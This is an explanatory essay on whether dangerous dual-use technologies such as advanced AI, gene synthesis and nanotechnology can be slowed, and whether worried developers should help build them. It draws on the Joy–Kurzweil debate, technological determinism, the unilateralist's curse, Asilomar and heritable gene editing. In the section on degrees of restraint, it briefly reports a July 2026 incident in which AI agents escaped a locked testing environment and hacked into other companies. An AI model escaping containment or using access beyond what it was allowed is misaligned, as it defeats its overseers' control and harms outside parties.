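# Can dangerous dual-use technologies be slowed, and should developers take part anyway?

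## The question and its terms

A dual-use technology can be used both for good and to cause serious harm. Laboratories use gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, to develop medicines, but a terrorist could use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Advanced AI is also dual-use. Such technologies raise the questions of whether anyone can slow or stop their development and whether people who think them dangerous should help build them.

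Physicists argued over both questions after Hiroshima. For the technologies of this century, a common starting point is Bill Joy's magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, concluded that humanity should give up some lines of research altogether.

### Joy's argument

Joy feared three fields: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people. He granted that together they might cure most diseases and lengthen lives considerably. But he argued that each field advances in small steps that look sensible individually but add up to great power and great danger.

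These fields differed from nuclear weapons mainly because their products could copy themselves. An engineered germ can keep multiplying after its release, and so could a molecular machine designed to copy itself, whereas a bomb goes off once. Joy had spent 25 years working largely on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or a network, and he expected far worse damage in the physical world. In genetics, he feared a plague released by an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory. In nanotechnology, he described a scenario that specialists called "gray goo", in which self-copying machines outcompete living things and turn the biosphere to dust within days.

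Joy thought wider access would make the new technologies more dangerous. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale operations. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could do what only states had managed before. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Knowledge is also hard to take back because anyone can copy it, whereas uranium has to be mined and refined.

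Joy's forecasts have held up unevenly. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level machine intelligence by about 2030, which no longer looks far-fetched. He also thought that a breakthrough in "assemblers", machines that would build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely by about 2020, but it did not come. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas calls Joy's understanding of the particular risks outdated in some ways, but his underlying question important and neglected.

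Joy did not expect scientists to stop voluntarily. His evidence was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, even though some of the physicists felt that perhaps it should end. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists, argued for continuing because the United Nations, then about to form, should know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy found this reason strange and thought the project continued because of momentum, with the first test almost ready. Commercial rewards, rather than war, drove the new fields, and there was no profit in publicising their dangers.

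Joy also considered whether people could defend themselves instead. Moving into space, he argued, would leave most people behind, and the same troubles might follow the emigrants. Eric Drexler, whose books had introduced Joy to the promise of nanotechnology, had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the whole biosphere. Joy answered that such a system could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack what it was supposed to protect. He then extended the point to genetics and robotics with little further argument, writing that shields would not be ready in time and that building them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. This is the weakest part of the essay, because the autoimmune objection fits a self-replicating shield, but it is hard to see how it would apply to an air filter.

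The remaining option was relinquishment, by which Joy meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so whoever invents them ends up arming its enemies. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) put the decision into law.

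Joy saw that his own case was different. An army can give up a weapon and keep the related medicine, but the new fields do not divide so neatly into military and civilian uses, and companies pursue them for their market value. Checking that nobody was doing the forbidden work would require monitoring on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and put trade secrets at risk. Scientists would also have to be willing to refuse work and report violations. Joy repeated a call by Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. He added that if he came to believe his own software work made the world more dangerous, he would have a duty to stop.

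### The first replies

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he opposed giving up whole fields. He argued that miniaturisation leads to nanotechnology, and that countless groups pursue it for different ends, so no one could cancel it as a single project. Because good and bad uses draw on the same knowledge, he argued, a broad ban would also deprive cancer patients of future treatments. He thought that any company or country that stopped would ruin itself economically, and that the work would continue underground, done only by "less stable, less responsible practitioners".

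Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant refusing to build specific dangerous things while allowing other work in the same fields to continue. One proposed guideline, from Drexler's Foresight Institute, called on nanotechnologists not to build physical machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another would bar self-replicating machines from carrying their own copying instructions, so that they would have to get them from a secure central server, where access could be denied. Kurzweil conceded that this second safeguard can't be applied to natural organisms, and he counted that as one way in which biotechnology is more dangerous than nanotechnology.

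Kurzweil supplemented these rules with regulators, computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, and countermeasures tailored to each technology, which he compared to an immune system. His test case was the computer virus. He estimated that viruses do less than 0.1 per cent as much harm as computers and networks do good. Computer viruses are not usually deadly, but he thought this strengthened his case, because people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. This inference is shaky, since an intense response does not help much if it comes late. Amodei points out that a germ spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across large populations.

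The two men agreed more than their reputations suggest. Both wanted technology to progress and some of it to be left undeveloped, but they disagreed about how much development anyone could prevent.

Other critics went further than Kurzweil. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that coercion would turn into a "frightening dystopia". Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, which is relatively easy to detect, so More saw no way for them to stop every company and hidden group from working on the new technologies. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In the excerpts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. He saw little hope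 of people judging a technology in advance if they cannot settle that question with hindsight.

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both worked with the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, countered that Joy had overlooked social forces that were already slowing technology. They recalled the 1950s forecast of a nuclear generator in every home, and noted that protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had since slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable in 1999, but a year later their makers faced consumer boycotts, and the seed company Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid argued that Joy looked at technology in isolation and so missed how society steers it. Their reply has aged badly in one respect, which is their confidence that computer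 science was nowhere near a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old.

### Degrees of holding back

Joy's word describes the most extreme form of restraint, which is any deliberate decision to delay, limit or forgo developing or deploying a technology that one could pursue. A single company can exercise restraint. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Much slow development isn't deliberate, so it doesn't count as restraint. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould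 on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Relinquishment, a form of restraint, means giving up a technology or a line of research indefinitely, as the United States did with biological weapons.

A moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined kind of work, with or without legal force. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, organised one among themselves and followed it with research guidelines. A moratorium can end after a set time or when certain conditions are met. The open letter covered in ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* asked for the first kind. A later statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of technology, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, "not lifted before" there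 is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. If such conditions are never met, the moratorium becomes relinquishment.

Pacing, the newest of these terms, means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without halting development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators have time to confirm it. People can support pacing without supporting a slowdown today. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes a July 2026 statement whose signatories ask the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

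### Research, deployment and spread

More drew one lesson from nuclear technology, and Brown and Duguid drew the opposite one. Both could be right, because More was writing about the spread of weapons technology to new countries, and Brown and Duguid were writing about the deployment of power stations. A measure can slow research on a technology, its use, or its spread to those who don't yet have it, and slowing one does not necessarily slow the others.

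In human genetic modification, deployment has been held back while research continues. Gene-editing tools exist, and a country that used them on its population might gain a competitive advantage, but Grace observes that countries barely pursue this, even though they have no explicit agreement not to. The person who edited the genes of babies in China went to prison. In the 1940s, Leo Szilard and fellow physicists instead tried to slow the spread of knowledge by arranging to withhold nuclear results from publication so that Germany could not use them, while research in the United States went ahead at great speed. Export controls on advanced chips similarly aim to delay rival countries' AI work while leaving developers at home free to continue. Kurzweil's warning about underground work also applies, since a research ban might bind every law-abiding laboratory and still fail to keep the technology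 from the people its supporters most feared.

Grace distinguishes three meanings of "slowing research": slowing progress in general, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting particular categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Grace connects the shift of effort with differential technological development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come first. Such a shift need not reduce the total amount of research.

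### How the two questions connect

Joy believed that humanity can hold these technologies back and that scientists should help by refusing to build them. Many developers reason instead that the technology will come whatever any one of them does, and that careful people should build it because careful builders are better than careless ones. Amodei stated the first premise for AI in January 2026, when he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable" and wrote that if one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". His first claim is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic or under pressures that societies cannot resist. His second concerns replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work at about the same time.

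Even if a technology is bound to arrive, it doesn't follow that careful developers should help build it. One more developer may speed its arrival or make the competition more reckless, in which case careful people do harm by joining something they could never have stopped. Some people have held roughly this combination of views about AI. Grace reports that people around her who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it, but that the advice not to speed it up was popular.

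One can also think that a technology can be slowed and that careful people should help build it in the meantime. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. Yet in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he backed coordinated and enforced limits on its development. Amodei had reached a milder version of this position by the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a halt infeasible but argues for slowing down, and he holds that a company run the way Anthropic intends to be lowers the overall risk from AI. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

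| | Joining lowers risk | Joining raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Development can be slowed** | Amodei, from September 2026; Carlsmith | Joy; Grace, tentatively |
| **Development cannot be slowed** | Kurzweil; Amodei, in January 2026 | People worried about AI whose views Grace reports |

Some of these placements are rough. Kurzweil's "cannot" applies to broad fields, and he thought narrow limits were both possible and necessary. He is in the left-hand column because he expected less responsible people to take over whatever responsible ones abandoned. Grace has no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI is worth making, but she lists declining to advance the technology among the ways to slow it. The top row also leaves out a dispute about who should do the slowing. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers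 worse, and insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but he does not want the companies in the race to police themselves.

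## Why dangerous technologies tend to get built

Long before chatbots existed, historians and philosophers argued over whether societies can steer technology, in a debate about technological determinism. Few scholars have accepted the label "determinist", which critics mostly use to dismiss a view. The views it is applied to are more modest than the label suggests, and some leave a lot of room for restraint.

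### What the determinists claimed

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits the economist Robert Heilbroner's article *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) with renewing the debate. Heilbroner started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. He found in it the claims that technology develops in a fixed order and that the technology of an age shapes its society. The first claim is the one that matters for slowing a technology. Heilbroner believed that any society that wants productive technology must master steam before hydroelectric power, and electricity before nuclear power.

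He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often come up with the same invention at about the same time. Technology rarely leaps ahead; nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. And he thought many scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years later. He attributed these patterns to limits on knowledge and skill. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but steam power wasn't useful until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and even then James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder.

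This is a good argument that technologies arrive in a certain order, but it doesn't show that they are inevitable. A technology can't arrive before its prerequisites, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it. In Heilbroner's own example, manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not become established in either country because there was too little demand from the government or the market. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner also thought that technology seems to develop on its own only in a particular period, when markets have freed technical change and the means of controlling it are still rudimentary.

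Readers disagree about how to interpret Langdon Winner's book *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Allan Dafoe studied determinism as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he counted Winner among the scholars who treated technology as a driving force that carries people along. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, considers that kind of reading a mistake. According to Dotson, Winner and the French thinker Jacques Ellul held that technology runs on its own because societies let it, by leaving innovators, experts and markets to sort good technologies from bad. If Dotson is right, this autonomy is a political failure that a society could in principle correct.

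Later scholars, the social constructivists, studied inventions up close and found that people pursued rival designs, made false starts and had no clear idea where they were heading. Nobody had settled in advance what a bicycle would look like, for example. Dafoe began his doctorate in a social constructivist department, where he was told that determinism was a straw man. He noticed that scholars who studied single decisions tended to find choice, while those who studied centuries tended to find something closer to determinism. In his analogy, wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on water, but an expert on ripples would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's effect on the tides just because nobody had yet explained how it worked.

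Dafoe (2015) separates several claims that critics tend to lump together. "Technological politics" means that people build their aims into things, as the planners of Paris did with straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach rioters. "Technological momentum" means that sunk costs make a path hard to leave, as with American cities laid out for cars. Another claim is that unintended consequences push societies in directions nobody chose. None of these implies that someone must build a given dangerous technology, though momentum is a reason to expect that stopping early is easier than stopping late. Dafoe also proposed his own mechanism for the stronger claim that some technologies spread whether or not people want them.

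### Competition between societies

Opponents of determinism liked to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through", a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism.

When a new technology first appears, any group is free to ignore it. But every way of life needs resources to sustain itself and spread, so groups compete for them, and a neighbour may attack even after centuries of peace. If one group gains an advantage by adopting the technology, the others come under pressure to adopt it too, and those that refuse lose resources to those that accept. Eventually the technology is everywhere, including in societies whose members would rather have lived without it. Often this happens without war, because leaders see the threat coming and adapt in advance. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel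 instead of crashing one plane after another.

His main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. That lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Within several decades it was strong enough to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

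Determinists and believers in restraint can both cite Japan's case as evidence. Competition eventually ended Japan's abstention, but a delay of 200 years would satisfy almost anyone who wants to slow a technology today. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to abstain. So the length of a delay depends on how exposed the abstainer is and how fast its rivals pull ahead.

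The theory works better over centuries and whole systems of states than for one decision. Wars are rare, so a state can skip a weapon in any given year and suffer nothing. Over several centuries and dozens of states, some state will find the advantage and it will matter in some war. The theory is therefore a rough guide to which technologies the surviving states will have, but a poor guide to whether a particular government will approve a particular programme next year. Dafoe gives individuals a large role at that smaller scale, and he explains his move to DeepMind partly by how much depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments. He also grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments.

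The mechanism has other limits. Competition rewards technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them. Advanced AI plausibly fits, since it could help both an economy and an army. But competition gives little reason to build a germ that would kill its makers' own population, except perhaps the fear that a rival might build one. The pressure also depends on someone adopting the technology first, because no state falls behind if every state holds back. Hindsight can also make the theory look stronger than it is, because it is easy to mistake the winner's weapons for the reason it won. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinist explanations without noticing.

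### Discoveries made more than once

Evidence of multiple discovery, in which people working separately find the same thing, suggests that one person often can't suppress a discovery by keeping quiet. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases in "Are inventions inevitable?". Merton (1963) observed that scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers and many others had repeatedly pointed out the pattern over the previous century and a half.

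The sociologist Robert Merton drew a much bolder conclusion than the list alone could support. In a 1961 passage in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that only discoveries made once need special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

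Heilbroner's constraints help explain why this happens. People with the same knowledge and tools can take the same next step, and they take it at about the same time because none of them could have taken it much earlier. Dafoe applies this to AI, arguing that the cost of computing limited both how early and how late breakthroughs were likely to come. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before those ideas had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, he argues, someone was likely to make the breakthroughs if nobody already had.

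There may also be several ways to achieve a capability, so blocking one may not prevent it. Heilbroner quotes S. C. Gilfillan, a writer on invention, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive.

A list of multiples, however, does not show what share of all discoveries had a second discoverer. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports the critics' objection that the theory fails to account for things discovered only once. Perhaps others were close behind and dropped the work when they read the news, or perhaps nobody else would have made the discovery for fifty years. The historical record looks the same either way. Merton's phrase "in principle" allowed him to count the discovery as a multiple in both cases, which makes his hypothesis very hard to refute. Cavendish is better evidence than most, because people who had never heard of his results could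 not have dropped their own work because of them. But a secret finding that nobody has ever repeated would not appear on any list.

Even a clear case of double discovery shows only that the knowledge was within reach, not that it would soon be used. Penicillin went undeveloped for years after Fleming's observation, and Hero's engine went without a practical use for much longer. The effect of withholding a result depends on how far behind rivals are. Withholding it achieves very little if a rival is a month behind, but delays the rival's access to it by ten years if the rival is that far behind.

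### One willing laboratory

Suppose that n laboratories could each build something dangerous, and that each decides on its own, with a probability p of going ahead. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, each laboratory's independent chance of going ahead, is 5 per cent. With 10 laboratories, the chance that at least one builds the technology is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With 100 laboratories, each no more reckless than before, it is 99.4 per cent. To bring the overall chance back down to 5 per cent with 100 laboratories, each could go ahead only about once in 2,000 such decisions.

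Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that good intentions aren't enough to stop dangerous technologies from being built. In their model, every agent wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone on balance, but nobody knows its true value. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error. The most optimistic agent therefore decides for everyone, however sensible the average estimate is. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, the chance p that a single agent mistakes the harmful action for a beneficial one and goes ahead is about 16 per cent. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about half.

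The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from auctions, where the winner tends to overpay because the highest bid is likely to come from somebody who has overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the people who valued the item less may include everyone else in the world who is interested in it.

Joseph Rotblat's story illustrates several of these mechanisms. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He vowed to tell no one, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought Germany was likely to build a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan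 Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

The formula treats the laboratories' decisions as independent, but in practice they seldom are. If all 100 relied on the same risk assessment, the chance of anyone going ahead would fall from 99.4 per cent to 5 per cent, but if that assessment were wrong, all 100 would go ahead. Sharing data and arguments has a similar but weaker effect. If those able to act hold a binding vote, the middle estimate decides the outcome instead of the most optimistic one. The American microbiologists who agreed to the recombinant DNA moratorium in 1974 also gave up deciding individually, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. National laws can replace individual decisions within a country, but the same problem remains between countries, where the most permissive government decides.

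Agents who can't communicate can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking whether the action would look worthwhile if everyone else able to take it had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, where agents expect good and bad projects equally often, a lone agent should act if it estimates the project's value to be above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

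In the formula, n counts only those who can finish the job alone, and they may be very few when a project needs a huge budget and thousands of staff. Joy's fear was in effect that n would grow as the required equipment became cheaper. The arithmetic also makes agreements to hold back harder to reach when they need every party's consent, because a single party that underrates an agreement can block it, as permanent members of the UN Security Council do with their vetoes.

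Critics reply that the world has benefited a lot from people who went ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that it is "not at all clear" that following their advice would have improved history. Their counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of the people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. They suggest that people remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse merely offset their timidity. Both suggestions are speculative. More directly, a good average record is a poor guide to an action that nobody could undo. Thomas Austin needed nobody's permission to release a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. He expected little harm, but the country has never got rid of the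 rabbits.

### Belief in inevitability

Dotson describes a "vicious circle" that starts when people believe a technology is coming regardless. Officials and citizens conclude that the state's job is to help people adapt, so they stop examining technologies in advance and leave the decisions to companies and engineers. The technology then arrives without any public choice, which seems to confirm that no choice was possible. Dotson's example is American farming in the mid-twentieth century, when powerful people used the new word "agribusiness" to present large-scale industrial agriculture as the inevitable next stage. This helped turn farm policy towards corporate subsidies.

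The same belief can start a race between rivals. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts how Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, written mainly by Leo Szilard, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. The Americans had been racing mostly against a programme they imagined, and Einstein came to regret signing. That doesn't make the belief foolish, because in 1939 ignoring a real German programme would have looked much more dangerous than racing against an imaginary one.

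The essay finds similar assumptions in talk about AI. In an October 2025 video, US senator Bernie Sanders said that everybody agrees AI will transform the world, and that the disagreement is over who will gain and lose. He proposed a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy, and insisted that the bad outcomes were avoidable. But he took the technology's arrival for granted and argued only about how to adapt to it.

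However, believing that a technology is coming is not enough to get it built. Forecasters in the 1950s predicted a nuclear generator in every home, which never happened. An expectation fulfils itself only when acting on it is enough to produce the expected result, and cost, physics or public opposition can prevent that. The belief that a technology is inevitable may also be true. Constructivists complain that talk of inevitable AI deprives citizens of the power to imagine alternatives. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need to know where they will meet resistance, or they will waste their effort.

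It is often hard to tell whether real competition or only the belief in it is driving a project. One test is whether the work stops when the supposed rival turns out to be absent. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered, so by that test, fear of a German bomb can't have been the only reason for it.

### The completion conjecture

The most sweeping claim of this kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide.

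The condition concerns development as a whole, so it would fail if humans went extinct or research permanently collapsed, but not if one field were banned. Bostrom argues that progress elsewhere would eventually open an indirect route to the forbidden capability, or make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort" would succeed. The conjecture is about capabilities, so it doesn't require anyone to build a particular machine.

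Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues. Permanently forgoing a dangerous capability would be an example of the second, so anyone who thinks this is achievable has to reject the conjecture, at least for that capability.

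A moratorium or a long delay is compatible with Bostrom's argument. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody develops a certain weapon. The chance that it exists is 63 per cent after 100 years and over 99 per cent after 500. If the annual chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance after 100 years is below 10 per cent. Both chances eventually approach certainty, but the weapon becomes more likely than not after about 70 years in the first case and about 700 in the second. If restraint grew stronger over time, the chance might never approach certainty. For example, if the annual chance started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the chance that the weapon would ever be developed would be only about 18 per cent. Bostrom's argument implies that the annual chance would instead rise, because neglected technologies become easier to develop as general knowledge grows.

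He also leaves open the order in which technologies arrive. Funding can bring some capabilities forward, and he says the results may depend on which technologies come first, on the laws and customs that surround them, and on whether anyone uses them. The conjecture is consistent with a vaccine arriving ten years before anyone can make the virus, or ten years after.

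## Restraint in biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

Bostrom's conjecture is about the very long run. Biology offers some of the best evidence on whether restraint can work over months or decades, because biologists and their funders have tried it repeatedly since the 1970s. These attempts have relied on voluntary promises, conditions on research grants, criminal law and checks on who buys synthetic DNA.

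### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), one early experiment, led by John Morrow, made scientists fear that genes for cancer or drug resistance might cross between species and escape from the laboratory. Entrepreneurs also saw a business opportunity in the work.

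In April 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at MIT. Their open letter, published in *Science* that July, asked scientists everywhere to stop the most dangerous recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to *Asilomar Conference*, the group also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to draft rules. Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, and many scientists protested. Yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed".

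The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Precautions for riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The conference led to the NIH guidelines of 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. NIH makes compliance a condition of its grants and requires institutions to register a biosafety committee (NIH, 2026). Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, though many chose to follow them.

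NIH began easing its guidelines in 1978. By then researchers had found that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium E. coli survived poorly in people, and nobody had traced any illness to recombinant DNA. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

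Critics object that Asilomar delayed very little and mainly kept regulators out. The organisers wanted the research to go ahead, and The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes guidelines meant to let it proceed "without undue risk". The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Oversight stayed with NIH, which also funded much of the research.

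Asilomar's defenders can reply that the moratorium was meant to allow time for writing safety rules, and it did. Scientists gave up months of work in a very competitive field without knowing whether the danger was real. NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence of safety came in, which is a sensible way to treat an unknown hazard. Asilomar also didn't keep every regulator out. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months starting in the summer of 1976, and in 1977 it passed an ordinance that covered private laboratories too.

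The critics are still right that the delay was short. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to a brief halt, but it provides little evidence of whether they would give up useful research permanently, because nobody asked them to.

### Heritable genome editing

Restraint has lasted longer in heritable genome editing, changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this look practical from about 2012. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Their statement had no legal force, but many countries already had laws against the practice. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration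 from considering applications for trials, through a clause it renews with the agency's annual budget.

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, broke the norm in 2018. He announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. China then added the offence to its criminal code. These sanctions probably deterred imitators, but they could not prevent the original experiment, which became public only after the twins were born.

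Start-ups began to test the norm again in 2025. In an interview on Michigan Public (2025), the entrepreneur Cathy Tie unveiled what became Manhattan Genomics, the first company to say publicly that it planned to make gene-edited babies. Undark (2026) names two others with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. A report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict, so the closures are weak evidence about the norm's strength. Tie told WIRED (*Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*) about plans for another company that would do some of the same work faster.

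Preventive is better funded, having raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Piquard (2026) found in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* that Preventive and another company, Origin Genomics, were still pursuing embryo editing in May 2026. National bans may simply move the work abroad. The journalist Katherine Long told the broadcaster KQED that Preventive was looking at other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

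The companies also have few potential customers. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. *Gene-edited babies are the future*, a commentary critical of the start-ups, points out that this fails in very few cases. Manhattan Genomics replied that some couples have too few embryos to choose from. The company estimates that editing could correct about 10 embryos with Huntington's disease and 35 with sickle cell disease each year among couples already using IVF. Such a small market could explain the lack of gene-edited babies about as well as the norm does. Demand might be very different if companies offered to enhance healthy children.

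### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen in ways that could make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. In 2011 researchers announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The announcement caused controversy, and bird flu researchers voluntarily halted their work for about a year. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they resumed in January 2013, a month before the US government published new rules.

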